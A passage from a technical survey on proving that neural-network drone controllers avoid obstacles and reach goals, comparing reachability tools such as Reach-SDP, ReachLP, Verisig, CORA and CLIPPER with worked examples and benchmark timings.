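(yⱼ − yᵢ)² ≤ (yⱼ − yᵢ)·(sⱼ − sᵢ)

because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, and never in the opposite direction. Clipping the command to the allowed range is equivalent to two more layers of ReLUs, so the tilt and thrust limits fit into the same framework.

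The one-unit example shows how such inequalities prove a bound. Here s = p + v − 3.5 and v' = v − 0.2y, and multiplying out the brackets confirms that

0.90 − v' = 0.2·(y − s) + 0.2·(p − 3.0) + 0.8·(1.0 − v)

The first bracket is nonnegative because y ≥ s, and the other two are nonnegative because of the limits of the starting box. So v' is at most 0.90, and the whole proof consists of the weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8.

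Reach-SDP searches for such weights automatically and allows products of the variables as well. It collects the state, the outputs of all units and the number 1 into a vector w, and writes each weighted sum as wᵀMw with one of three matrices:

- wᵀ·M_in(P)·w is at least 0 whenever the state lies in the current set.
- wᵀ·M_mid(Q)·w is at least 0 whenever the unit outputs in w are the ones the network really computes.
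- wᵀ·M_out(S)·w is at most 0 exactly when the next state lies in the proposed enclosure.

P and Q hold the weights, and S holds the size and shape of the enclosure. A solver looks for values that satisfy

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0

which means that wᵀ times this sum times w is never positive, for any vector w at all.

When w describes the real step from a state in the current set, the first two terms are at least 0. The total is at most 0, so the third term must be at most 0, which means the next state lies in the enclosure. This holds for every state in the current set, so the enclosure contains the whole next reachable set. The enclosure may have to be larger than necessary, because the inequality must also hold for vectors w that no real flight produces.

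The solver picks the ellipsoid with the smallest volume that satisfies the inequality. Finding it is a semidefinite program, which is convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. For a network with two layers of 32 units, the matrices are 77 by 77. The solver then repeats the calculation from the new ellipsoid for the next time step.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on their own neural network that imitates MPC. The starting set was an ellipsoid centred on the position (4.7, 4.7, 3.0) metres and a velocity of 0.95 m/s in the x direction. It extended 5 cm from its centre in each position coordinate and 1 cm/s in each velocity coordinate. After one second, or ten time steps, the drone had to be in a goal box with x between 3.7 and 4.1 metres, y between 2.5 and 3.5 metres, and z between 1.2 and 2.6 metres.

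The unsafe set included everything beyond x = 5, which acted as a wall. The drone started about 30 centimetres from this wall and was flying towards it. With a tilt limit of 20 degrees, the fastest and furthest-forward drone in the starting set needs about 13 centimetres to stop, leaving roughly 12 centimetres to the wall. The ten ellipsoids were tight enough to prove that every flight avoids the wall and reaches the goal.

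The proof covers only the drone's position. The stated constraints also limit each velocity component to 1 m/s, but no drone could obey that limit and reach the goal, which requires moving at least 1.15 metres in the y direction within one second. The permitted positions form a convex box, with no obstacle inside it for the drone to steer around.

### Linear programs and smaller starting sets

Semidefinite programs become slow to solve as the network grows. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) replaces them with linear programs. Its method, ReachLP, bounds each unit's output between two straight lines. For example, when the input s is between −0.2 and 0.3, the output of a ReLU lies between s and 0.6·(s + 0.2). These bounds allow some outputs that the unit never produces, such as −0.2 at s = −0.2, where the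 true output is 0.

Combining these lines layer by layer gives two linear functions of the state, a lower and an upper bound on the network's command. The dynamics are linear too, so finding the largest possible next position or speed is a linear program. The linear bounds keep much of the information about how the command depends on the state, which interval arithmetic discards.

Splitting the starting set makes the lines fit better. Cutting the example's starting set at s = 0 makes the ReLU exactly linear on each side, so the slack disappears. ReachLP follows each piece separately, and the union of the results encloses all flights.

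*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, compared several methods on a system with one position and one velocity. The controller was a network with two layers of five units, trained to copy MPC. In the table, "excess area" is the area of the enclosure divided by the area of the smallest box around the simulated states, minus one.

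| Method | Run time | Excess area |
|---|---|---|
| Network and dynamics bounded separately | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| ReachLP | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| ReachLP, starting set in 16 pieces | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, starting set in 16 pieces | 670.26 s | 12 |

The first row shows the result of allowing both extremes of the command in every state, as interval arithmetic did in the example. In the other rows, quick bounds on many pieces did better than a slow bound on the whole set. ReachLP with 16 pieces was about six times tighter than unsplit Reach-SDP and ran about 160 times faster. ReachLP's speed advantage also grew with the depth of the network. For a network of ten layers, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds and unsplit ReachLP took less than one.

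The earlier version also includes a failed proof attempt on a safe system. ReachLP without splitting could not verify a five-step reach-avoid property that the other three methods verified for the same network.

Everett and colleagues' method took 0.11 seconds to compute boxes that contain every state the quadrotor model could reach over 12 time steps. Their first version took 4.89 seconds, before they found a formula that solves the linear programs directly when the set of states is a box. The method also allows for bounded errors in the sensor readings and the dynamics, which Reach-SDP as published does not. In the quadrotor test, the errors were at most 0.001 in each measured position or velocity and 0.005 in each equation of the model. These errors are far smaller than the disturbance in Tagliabue and How's tests, where simulated wind pushed the drone with a force of at least a quarter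 of its weight. Everett and colleagues' quadrotor test compared the boxes with simulated flights and included no obstacle.

### Splitting only where it helps

Even splitting gets expensive quickly in six dimensions. Cutting every side of the starting box in half gives 64 pieces, and cutting every side into ten gives a million. Branch and bound avoids most of this work by splitting only the pieces that still matter. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, used it to place each face of the enclosure as close to the true reachable set as a chosen tolerance allows. To find the highest possible speed after one step, for instance, the method works as follows:

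1. Calculate the next speed from the centre of each piece. A real flight achieves this value, so the true maximum is at least as high as the best of them.
2. Calculate an upper limit for each piece, which is the value at its centre plus L·r. Here r is the distance from the centre to a corner, and L is a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much the next speed can change per unit of distance between starting states.
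3. Discard every piece whose upper limit is below the best value found so far.
4. Split the pieces with the highest upper limits along their longest side.
5. Repeat until the highest upper limit is within the tolerance of the best value.

In the one-unit example, the centre of the starting box gives a speed of 0.850. With L = 0.825 and r = 0.071, the upper limit is 0.908, while the true maximum is 0.900. Splitting the box into four equal squares, with sides half as long, lowers the highest upper limit to 0.904 and halves the gap between it and the true maximum.

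The method needs to compute L only once per face at each time step, using a semidefinite program, and can then use it for every piece. It also rotates its boxes to align with a sample of simulated flights, which reduces the wrapping effect. The simulations affect only the boxes' orientation, so the enclosure is valid even if the sample misses the most extreme flights.

A network whose output changes little when its input changes has a small L and is easier to verify. On the two-state system, with a tolerance of 0.001, Entesari and colleagues needed about 8,800 pieces for an ordinary network and 2,900 for one they had trained to have a smaller L. Obstacles make it harder to keep L small, because the network may have to switch from a hard left roll to a hard right roll within a few millimetres. Such a network has a very large L, and the method would have to cut the region around the switch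 into very small pieces.

*Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* reduces slack in two further ways. It derives the directions of the enclosure's faces from the matrices of the network and the dynamics, so the shape adapts to the reachable set at each step. It also treats several time steps as one deep network and bounds them directly from the original starting box. In the one-unit example, this gives the exact limit of 3.485 metres because it adds no new box between the steps. However, the combined network gets deeper with every step and takes longer to bound.

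That paper also timed three of the methods on the same quadrotor problem and the same computer, for 12 time steps:

| Method | Run time |
|---|---|
| ReachLP, with simulations deciding where to split | 18.8 s |
| Adaptive polytopes | 214 s |
| ReachLipBnB, with a tolerance of 0.001 | 2,170 s |
| ReachLP, with even splitting | unfinished after 27 hours |

In this comparison, slower methods did not always give tighter estimates of the reachable set. Adaptive polytopes ran ten times faster than ReachLipBnB and still fitted the set closely after 12 steps, judging by plots of two of the six state variables. ReachLP had a shorter run time, but the paper gives no numerical measure of tightness for the quadrotor.

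Run times from different papers are hard to compare. On the two-state system, Reach-SDP took 42.57 seconds in Everett and colleagues' test and 2.01 seconds in Entesari and colleagues' test, which used a different computer and a slightly different network.

### Following the sides of a box

*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) showed that interval methods can give tighter bounds than the example suggests. Its method works in continuous time and treats the lower and upper limits of each state variable as the variables of a larger system, which has twelve variables for the six-state quadrotor. Simulating this system once gives, for each moment, a box that contains the state of every flight.

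The improvement is possible because a drone can exceed the upper limit on speed only if it is already flying at that limit. In the example, the method therefore has to consider only drones with v = 1.0 when it moves the upper limit. The weakest braking among them is −2·(3.0 + 1.0 − 3.5) = −1.0, whereas plain interval arithmetic gives −0.8.

Jafarpour and colleagues compute limits on the network's command using the same kind of straight-line bounds as ReachLP. They report that their method matches the best existing one on linear systems with discrete time steps, and it also handles nonlinear dynamics and disturbances. Like Taylor models, it covers the motion between time steps, so a possible collision there can't go undetected.

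### Working backwards from the obstacle

The calculation can also run backward, starting from the unsafe set and finding the earlier states from which the drone would enter it. The result does not depend on X₀, so an operator could check any proposed starting state against it before take-off.

Everett and colleagues define the backward reachable set as all states from which some permitted sequence of commands leads to the target set. Their backprojection set contains only the states from which the network's own commands lead there.

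Suppose the forbidden zone in the one-unit example begins at 3.51 metres and the permitted accelerations range from −3.6 to 3.6 m/s², which corresponds to a tilt limit of 20 degrees. After two steps, the drone's position is p + 0.2v + 0.01u, where u is the first command. From p = 3.3 and v = 1.0, full forward acceleration takes the drone to 3.536, so this state is in the two-step backward reachable set. The network's actual command is to brake with u = −1.6, and the drone reaches only 3.484, so the state is not in the two-step backprojection set. But the third step takes the drone to 3.553, so the state is in the three-step backprojection set. A safety check therefore needs the backprojection sets for every number of steps up to the time limit.

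An approximate backprojection set for a goal must lie inside the true set, so that every state in it leads to the goal. For an obstacle, the approximation must contain the true set, so that every state outside it is safe.

Everett and colleagues' algorithm computes an inner approximation. It first ignores the network and draws a box around the backward reachable set. It then divides the box into cells, bounds the network's command in each, and keeps the states that would enter the target under every command within those bounds. If the target is an obstacle, a drone could start outside the resulting set and still crash, because the bounds include commands that the network never gives in that state.

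The box from the first stage rules out collisions because it contains every state from which some permitted command leads to the obstacle, but it is overcautious because it also includes states that the network would handle safely. Keeping only the states from which at least one command within the bounds leads to the obstacle would give a tighter set that still rules out collisions. Everett and colleagues demonstrated their algorithm for a single step of the two-state system.

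### An MPC copy and two spheres

In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (May 2026), Entesari and Fazlyab applied branch and bound to a network trained to steer the six-state quadrotor around two spheres. Following a 2024 paper by Sharifi and Fazlyab, they used a predictive controller that flies the quadrotor past the spheres to the origin. They trained a network with two layers of 32 units to copy this controller, then computed bounds containing all the network's flights from a box of starting states over ten steps, or one second.

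Their units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. A smooth network has a well-defined slope and curvature everywhere, and the new method, HiTAB, uses both to improve the bounds in branch and bound. Let f be the value to be bounded, such as the position of the drone in some direction after the next step. Within a distance r of a piece's centre, f exceeds its value at the centre by at most each of these amounts:

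- Value only: L₀·r
- Value and slope: g·r + ½·L₁·r²
- Value, slope and curvature: g·r + ½·λ·r² + (1/6)·L₂·r³

Here g is the steepness of f at the centre, and λ is its greatest upward curvature there, or zero if f curves downwards in every direction. The constants L₀, L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the value, slope and curvature of f can change anywhere. ReachLipBnB uses the first bound.

Which bound is best depends on the size of the piece. With the illustrative values g = 0.5, λ = 4, L₀ = 3, L₁ = 20 and L₂ = 200, the amounts for r = 0.3 are 0.90, 1.05 and 1.23, so the simplest bound is best. For r = 0.05 they are 0.150, 0.050 and 0.034, and the order reverses. HiTAB calculates all three and uses the smallest. The extra information therefore helps late in the search, when the pieces are small.

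L₂ was the difficult part to calculate. Entesari and Fazlyab derived a rule that computes it layer by layer from the network's weights, which they believe is the first practical method for doing so. Their pieces are boxes rather than balls, which makes the bound somewhat looser. They enclose each box in a larger round region to cover its corners, and this multiplies the curvature term by the number of states, here six.

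The table compares HiTAB with the method from Sharifi and Fazlyab's paper, which uses the value and the slope. It gives averages and standard deviations over ten runs.

| Tolerance | Method | Branches | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Value and slope | 908,000 ± 36,500 | 320.4 ± 13.4 s |
| 0.01 | HiTAB | 119,700 ± 9,300 | 108.7 ± 11.5 s |
| 0.001 | Value and slope | 1,613,000 ± 113,800 | 555.0 ± 44.6 s |
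| 0.001 | HiTAB | 434,800 ± 26,400 | 531.4 ± 37.1 s |

At the looser tolerance, HiTAB needed about an eighth as many branches as the earlier method and about a third of the time. At the tighter tolerance, it needed about a quarter as many branches, but the difference in run time was smaller than the variation between runs. Each branch takes HiTAB longer because it must calculate the curvature in every direction and find the largest. Dividing the run times by the branches gives about 0.9 milliseconds per branch at the looser tolerance and 1.2 at the tighter one, compared with about 0.35 for the earlier method. The software ran on an ordinary processor, and Entesari and Fazlyab expect a version for graphics processors to be much faster.

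At each step, the tolerance limits how far each face of the enclosure may lie from its best possible position, given the previous enclosure. The wrapping effect adds further error from step to step, so a tolerance of 0.001 doesn't mean that the last enclosure is accurate to a millimetre. The experiment measures how much computation the enclosures take, but the paper doesn't report how much room they leave between the drone and the spheres.

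### How much the proofs cover

The starting sets are tiny. The box in the quadrotor comparison measures 2 by 10 by 5 centimetres, and each velocity component varies by only 0.2 millimetres per second. To know that a drone is in this box, an operator would have to measure its velocity to within a tenth of a millimetre per second. Covering one cubic metre of positions, with velocities of up to 1 m/s in either direction along each axis, would take 10¹⁶ such boxes. Larger boxes would reduce that number, but the bounds on each would be looser or take longer to compute. Hu and colleagues' ellipsoid allowed velocity errors 100 times larger, but these were still at most one centimetre per second from the intended velocity.

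Some larger starting sets can't be proved safe because they aren't safe. If flights from some starts in a set pass a ball on the left and flights from others pass it on the right, some flights from the set hit the ball, so even the tightest enclosure of the flights overlaps it. In level flight, a proof can therefore usually succeed only if all flights pass on the same side.

The networks are also small. Andersson and colleagues' network for avoiding three people had over 200 times as many weights as one with two layers of 32 units. For networks that steer by camera, a proof would also need a model of what the camera sees from each position. Everett and colleagues say that using these methods on real safety-critical systems requires realistic sensor models.

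The quadrotor proofs and enclosures end after 1 to 1.2 seconds. At 5 m/s, that is long enough to pass a single ball, but the results don't cover the flight after that. In the one-unit example, tracking proved that for five steps the drone stays out of a forbidden zone that begins at 3.51 metres. On the sixth step, a tenth of a second later, the drone that started furthest forward and fastest reaches 3.530 metres, which is inside the zone. The proof is still correct because it covers only the first five steps.

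## Proofs in continuous time and on the full quadrotor model

Most of the proofs on the simplified model check the drone's state only when the network issues a command, so they can miss a collision between commands. A drone that is in the same place at two successive checks may still have moved between them. If it drifts towards a wall at 0.36 m/s and accelerates away from it at 3.6 m/s² for 0.2 seconds, it gets 1.8 centimetres closer to the wall before returning to where it was.

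A proof in continuous time encloses the drone's whole motion. The tools that produce such proofs also handle nonlinear equations, so they can work on the twelve-state model, in which the drone takes time to tilt. Most of these tools use Taylor models.

### A polynomial plus an error interval

A Taylor model of a function f over a range D consists of a polynomial p and an error interval I. The polynomial matches f and its derivatives, up to a chosen order, at the centre of D. Everywhere in D,

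f(x) = p(x) + e, for some e in I

For inputs between −0.3 and 0.3, for example, tanh(s) equals s to within 0.009, and s − s³/3 to within 0.0004.

For a moving drone, the polynomial also contains time. The one-dimensional drone in the earlier example starts at position p₀ with speed v₀ and brakes with the command −2·(p₀ + v₀ − 3.5). If it holds this command for 0.1 seconds, its position t seconds into the step is

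p₀ + v₀·t − (p₀ + v₀ − 3.5)·t²

This formula is exact for every starting state in the box and every moment of the step, so the error interval is zero. The sines and cosines in the twelve-state model cannot be written exactly as polynomials, so tools approximate the motion by Picard iteration. They insert a trial polynomial into the equations of motion, integrate to get a better one, and repeat. They then look for an error interval that the integration maps into itself, which guarantees that the interval contains the true error throughout the step.

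Adding two Taylor models adds their polynomials and their intervals. Multiplying them gives

(p₁, I₁) · (p₂, I₂) = (p₁·p₂, Int(p₁)·I₂ + Int(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂)

where Int(p) is a range for p from interval arithmetic. The polynomials record how each quantity depends on the starting state. The error intervals carry no such record, so they tend to grow with every operation.

### Through the network

The network's output for a whole set of states must also be a Taylor model. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, found a way to reuse software for moving systems. They worked with the sigmoid σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), an S-shaped function much like tanh. If g(τ) = σ(τ·s), then

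dg/dτ = s·g·(1 − g)

with g = ½ at τ = 0 and g = σ(s) at τ = 1. Each layer of the network therefore behaves like a small physical system that runs for one unit of artificial time, and a program that encloses the drone's motion can enclose the layer's output as well.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Verisig 2.0*, expand each unit directly instead, with a procedure from *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020). For each layer, the tool does the following:

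1. Apply the layer's weights to the incoming Taylor models.
2. Bound each unit's input with interval arithmetic.
3. Replace the unit's S-shaped function with a Taylor polynomial around the middle of that range, and bound the error with Taylor's theorem.
4. Insert the incoming Taylor models into this polynomial.

Interval arithmetic treats the incoming set as an upright box, which fits badly if the set is long, thin and diagonal. A set two units long and 0.2 wide, lying at 45 degrees, needs an upright box with six times its area. Verisig 2.0 therefore rotates the coordinates before it expands the units. It first scales the variables to lie between −1 and 1, which makes the linear terms of the polynomials the largest source of slack. It then factors the matrix of these terms into Q·R, where Q is a rotation and R is triangular, and uses Q to define the new coordinates.

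Shrink wrapping removes error intervals that have grown anyway. Suppose the state is x = 0.09a ± 0.01, where a is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and the feedback changes it to x − 0.5x. The polynomial parts partly cancel, leaving 0.045a, but the error parts add up to ±0.015 because the tool doesn't record that both come from the same x. The bound on the next state is therefore ±0.06. Shrink wrapping first replaces x with 0.1a, which covers the same range without an error interval. The next state is then 0.05a, which gives a tighter bound of ±0.05.

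The replacement discards information about how the state variables depend on each other, so doing it too often makes the enclosure worse. Verisig 2.0 does it only when the error interval is larger than 0.000001 and also larger than 1% of the Taylor model's total range.

### A network that follows a moving point

The quadrotor benchmark for these tools uses the six-state model and a reference point that moves along a planned path. In 2018, Ivanov and colleagues trained its network with a method that Rubies Royo and colleagues had published the same year. The optimal way to stay close to such a path is to set every command to one of its limits: ±0.1 radians for pitch, ±0.1 radians for roll, and 7.81 or 11.81 m/s² for thrust. These limits give eight combinations, so the network is a classifier that picks one of them. Ivanov and colleagues sampled states over the planning horizon and trained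 one network for each time step, stopping when two consecutive networks had similar training errors. They kept the last network, which has two layers of 20 tanh units.

The equations describe the drone relative to the reference point. In the version that Verisig 2.0 uses, they are

dx₁/dt = x₄ − 0.25, dx₂/dt = x₅ + 0.25, dx₃/dt = x₆

dx₄/dt = 9.81·u₁, dx₅/dt = −9.81·u₂, dx₆/dt = u₃ − 9.81

where x₁ to x₃ are the position offsets, x₄ to x₆ the drone's velocity, u₁ and u₂ the tilt commands and u₃ the thrust. The terms of 0.25 come from the reference point's velocity. According to *POLAR-Express* (2023), this velocity changes after two, four and five seconds of a six-second flight. The benchmark is therefore a hybrid system, meaning one that switches between sets of equations, and many tools can't handle it.

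In the 2018 test, the drone started at rest within five centimetres of the reference point in x and in y, and had to stay within 0.32 metres of it in every coordinate for 30 commands. Ivanov and colleagues cut the starting square into 16 smaller ones and proved the property for each. Each proof took between 11 and 59 minutes, and all 16 took seven and a half hours. The proofs were slow because of the eight fixed commands. When a set of states straddles the boundary between two commands, the proof has to cover both, and the number of command sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the flight.

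Ivanov and colleagues later compared tools on just one of these squares, with x₁ between 0.025 and 0.05 and x₂ between 0 and 0.025. This square had taken the least time in 2018.

| Tool | Time |
|---|---|
| Verisig 2.0, 40 processor cores | 636 s |
| Verisig 2.0, one core | 697 s |
| Verisig | 703 s |
| ReachNN* | not applicable |
| NNV | not applicable |

The rotation and shrink wrapping hardly helped on the quadrotor. Its network has only 40 hidden units, so there was less to gain from handling the network better. On a three-state system with a much larger network, three layers of 100 sigmoid units, Verisig took 1,063 seconds, while Verisig 2.0 took 196 seconds on one core and 51 on 40 cores.

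### From tracking error to a margin

The benchmark's obstacles appear neither in the equations nor in the network's inputs, but a bound on the tracking error is enough to avoid them if the planned path leaves enough room. If each coordinate of the drone's position stays within 0.32 metres of the reference point's, the drone is never more than 0.32·√3, or about 0.55, metres from that point. Suppose the drone's centre must stay at least 0.7 metres from the centre of a ball. A planned path that stays at least 1.25 metres from the ball's centre is then safe, whatever its direction. For a straight path parallel to one axis, an offset of 1.02 metres from the ball's centre along another axis is enough.

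This margin serves the same purpose as the tube in robust MPC, except that the researchers proved it for an already trained network instead of designing the controller around it. The planner chooses whether to pass the ball on the left or right, and the network only has to follow the planned path. The proof covers any ball position that the path clears by the margin, whereas a network that chooses its own path around the ball needs a new proof for each position.

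The safety margin takes up so much space that the reference point, moving at 0.25 m/s along each axis, needs more than a second to cover the margin's width on one side. The proof also covers only one planned path, and only drones that start exactly at rest and at the planned height. For a single, exactly known starting state, simulating the path that is hardest to follow bounds the deviation from every other path, but that argument doesn't extend to a range of starting states.

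Ivanov and colleagues turned ±0.32 into a goal the drone has to reach, which doesn't limit how far it strays on the way. An obstacle margin needs the 2018 version, in which the bound holds throughout the flight.

### The twelve-state benchmark

Since 2019, developers of verification tools have compared their tools on neural network controllers in an annual friendly competition at ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, in which four tools ran on the same hardware and attempted 12 benchmarks.

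One benchmark uses the full twelve-state quadrotor model. Its neural network controller has three layers of 64 sigmoid units. Every 0.1 seconds it sets the thrust and the roll and pitch torques, while the yaw torque stays at zero. The drone starts level and not rotating. Each position coordinate can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4 metres, and each velocity component between −0.4 and 0.4 m/s. The controller has five seconds, or 50 commands, to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and hold it there.

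| Tool | Result in 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved | 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proved | 3,466 s |
| JuliaReach | inconclusive | 10 s |
| immrax | no result reported | – |

CORA encloses the states in polynomial zonotopes, which are sets with curved sides described by a polynomial. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with linear functions and the drone's motion with Taylor models, and it had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach found a proof only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of the six directions. Sasaki and colleagues write that outcomes across all benchmarks were essentially the same as in 2025. The times were also broadly comparable, except that JuliaReach became several times faster on some other benchmarks.

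The property concerns only altitude. A drone that starts with a sideways speed of 0.4 m/s and never slows down would drift two metres in five seconds, and it could hit a real wall and still satisfy the property. Altitude is also the easiest coordinate to control, because a level drone can change it by adjusting thrust, without tilting first.

It is also unclear whether the benchmark tests imitation, because Sasaki and colleagues don't explain how the quadrotor's network was trained. They do explain that the suite's network for a simple car model learned from a predictive controller, and that its network for turning a rigid body learned from another known controller. The proofs by CORA and CROWN-Reach are valid however the quadrotor's network was trained.

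### Working from both ends

An enclosure gets looser with every step forward, so one way to save effort is to stop the forward calculation early and have it meet a second one that runs backwards from the obstacle. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, March 2026) describes such a method, which divides a flight of T steps into F steps of forward analysis and B steps of backward analysis, with at least three quarters of them forward.

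To prove that the drone avoids an obstacle, FABRIC shows that none of the forward enclosures touches the obstacle during the first F steps. It also computes outer approximations of all states from which the drone could hit the obstacle in at most B steps. If the last forward enclosure does not overlap these either, the drone cannot hit the obstacle within F + B steps. To prove that the drone reaches its goal, FABRIC shows that the last forward enclosure lies inside the set of states from which the drone is certain to reach it.

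FABRIC's new work is mostly on the backward sets. It starts from the entire operating region and writes enclosures of the dynamics and the network as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be integers, for example to record whether a ReLU is on or off. Solving the program gives the smallest and largest values of each state variable among the states from which the system might enter the obstacle. These values define a smaller box, on which the dynamics can be enclosed more tightly, and FABRIC repeats the calculation from that box.

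To find a set of states that all reach the goal, FABRIC samples states, keeps those that provably reach it, fits a box among them, and checks the whole box with a forward proof.

FABRIC has no quadrotor result. The nearest test is a rigid body with six states, three for orientation and three for rotation, which resembles the rotational half of a quadrotor model. Its networks imitate a predictive controller. Repeating the backward calculation made the outer sets about 200 times smaller. Over ten steps, FABRIC proved the avoid property in about 60% of the time that forward analysis needed. But forward analysis proves both properties in one run, and FABRIC, which proves them separately, took roughly twice as long to prove both. FABRIC did better on a car model, where it proved both properties over 50 steps in less than half the time that forward analysis needed.

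### Branch and bound over the whole flight

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues described a verifier called CLIPPER, which treats the entire flight as one large network. At each time step, the state feeds both the controller and the equations of motion, and a sum of their outputs gives the next state. CLIPPER puts linear lower and upper bounds on every nonlinear part, including units of the network and terms like v·cos θ in the dynamics. For the dynamics, it computes bounds on a grid of points and fits one plane below them all and one above. It can carry the linear bounds back through all the steps to the starting state, which reduces the wrapping effect.

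If the bounds are too loose for a proof, CLIPPER splits the problem. It can divide the inputs of a single unit or the state at any time step, including mid-flight. It picks the split that it estimates will tighten the final bound the most. With the same number of pieces, allowing mid-flight splits gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting set.

CLIPPER produced results for 10 of the 12 test cases that Akinwande and colleagues took from the 2025 ARCH competition, more than any of the five tools they compared it with. It failed on the twelve-state quadrotor and one other case. CORA, CROWN-Reach and immrax were also inconclusive on the quadrotor, and the other two tools don't support it.

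In the competition, CORA proved the same property in 33 seconds, but for a different system. Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with 0.1-second Euler steps, in which the drone's velocity and rotation rates stay at their starting values for the whole step. This changes how the drone responds to the network, so a proof or a failure in one version doesn't carry over to the other.

### What makes a proof expensive

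For the quadrotor, the size of the starting set had the clearest effect on verification. JuliaReach failed on the full set but succeeded on the smaller one, with the same twelve states and network over the same five seconds.

More states make a large starting set harder to handle, because a tool may have to split it in more directions. The competition's rigid-body benchmark has six states and a network of the same size and type as the quadrotor's. CROWN-Reach took 3 seconds to run on it and almost an hour on the quadrotor. The number of states can't account for the whole difference, since the rigid body also starts in a much smaller set and its test covers three seconds of motion instead of five. In the Euler version, CLIPPER took 15 seconds to enclose the flights of a twelve-state aeroplane over 20 steps, so twelve states are not an obstacle in themselves.

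A long flight with frequent commands gives errors more chances to build up. One benchmark asks a network to balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds with a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 steps in total. Only the tool CORA proved that the network succeeds, after reducing the starting set to 40% of its width in every direction. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the other tools fail because the network and state interact repeatedly.

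How much network width affects analysis time depends on the method. On a car that has to climb a hill, Verisig 2.0 took 52 seconds on one core for two layers of 16 units and 4,311 seconds for two layers of 200. In the FABRIC experiments, a fourfold increase in width raised the time for forward analysis of the rigid body by only 3%. CLIPPER can split individual units but never did so on the competition's benchmarks, because most of the slack came from the equations of motion. Only seven of the 500 units in the car model's network could be either on or off across the states in question. Faster methods for analysing the network alone would therefore help little with these systems.

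How a network is trained can matter more than its size when proving it safe. In the competition's only benchmark for steering around an obstacle, a simple four-state robot drives past a square, controlled by either of two networks of identical size. Researchers trained the first with ordinary reinforcement learning and the second by updating its weights using whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the first network safe and 2.3 seconds for the second, while JuliaReach and immrax succeeded only with the second. Researchers originally developed this kind of training for supervised learning, which means it could also be used on networks that imitate MPC.

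## Guarantees without a time limit, and checks made during flight

The proofs described so far cover only a fixed period of flight, so the drone could still crash just after that period ends. Two approaches have no time limit. The first is to find a set of safe states that the closed loop never leaves. The second is to check each command during flight and replace the dangerous ones, so that safety depends on the check instead of the network.

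### Staying inside a safe set

A set S is invariant if a drone that starts anywhere in S is still in S one step later:

f(x, π(x)) lies in S for every x in S

Checking that the drone stays in S for one step is enough, because it then starts the next step in S and the same argument applies. If S contains no unsafe state, the drone never collides. In a controlled invariant set, each state has at least one allowed command that keeps the drone in the set, but the network might not choose such a command.

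Suppose a drone is flying at v metres per second straight towards a forbidden zone d metres away. If it can brake at 3.6 m/s², as in the earlier examples, it needs v²/7.2 metres to stop. The states with d ≥ v²/7.2 form a controlled invariant set, because full braking keeps the drone in that set. The states with d ≥ 0 do not form one, because they include states where the drone is already too close to stop in time.

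A control barrier function h turns such a set into a rule for commands. It is negative in every unsafe state, and from every state with h ≥ 0 some allowed command must achieve

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

for a chosen constant γ. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, so a drone that obeys the rule never crosses.

For the braking drone, h = d − v²/7.2. If u is its acceleration towards the zone, the rule becomes

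u ≤ 3.6·(γ·h/v − 1)

With γ = 2 and a speed of 2 m/s, a drone two metres from the zone may accelerate at up to 1.6 m/s². At one metre it must brake at 2.0 m/s² or more, and at 56 centimetres it must brake fully. The rule never requires more than 3.6 m/s² of braking, so the drone can always follow it.

The simpler choice h = d fails because its rate of change is −v, which no command can alter instantly, so a drone that arrives too fast cannot satisfy the rule. Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Close*, found a similar problem when they simulated a spacecraft flying around a spherical keep-out zone. A predictive controller that constrained only the distance reached states where it could not avoid the zone without exceeding the thrust limits. Their barrier includes a braking allowance like the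 v²/7.2 above.

A Lyapunov function V shows that the drone also reaches its target. V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it must fall at every step:

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x)

In the earlier system x' = 1.1x + u, the expert gives x' = 0.5x, so V = x² falls by 75% per step. The failed copy gives x' = 1.05x, so V rises by about 10%. If V falls throughout a region, every set of the form V ≤ c inside that region is invariant.

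A reach-avoid property therefore needs a barrier function for the avoid half and a Lyapunov function for the reach half. A quadratic V can sometimes serve as both, but its invariant sets are ellipsoids, which can't bend around a ball-shaped obstacle. It can prove safety only for starting states whose ellipsoid around the target doesn't intersect the obstacle.

### Proving stability with integer variables

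A Lyapunov function proves stability only if its condition holds in every state under the network's actual commands. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) checks this by writing the network and the expert into one optimisation problem.

A ReLU with input s between m and M, where m is negative and M positive, has output y if and only if some β equal to 0 or 1 satisfies

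y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ s − m·(1 − β), y ≤ M·β

With β = 1 the unit is on and y = s. With β = 0 it is off and y = 0.

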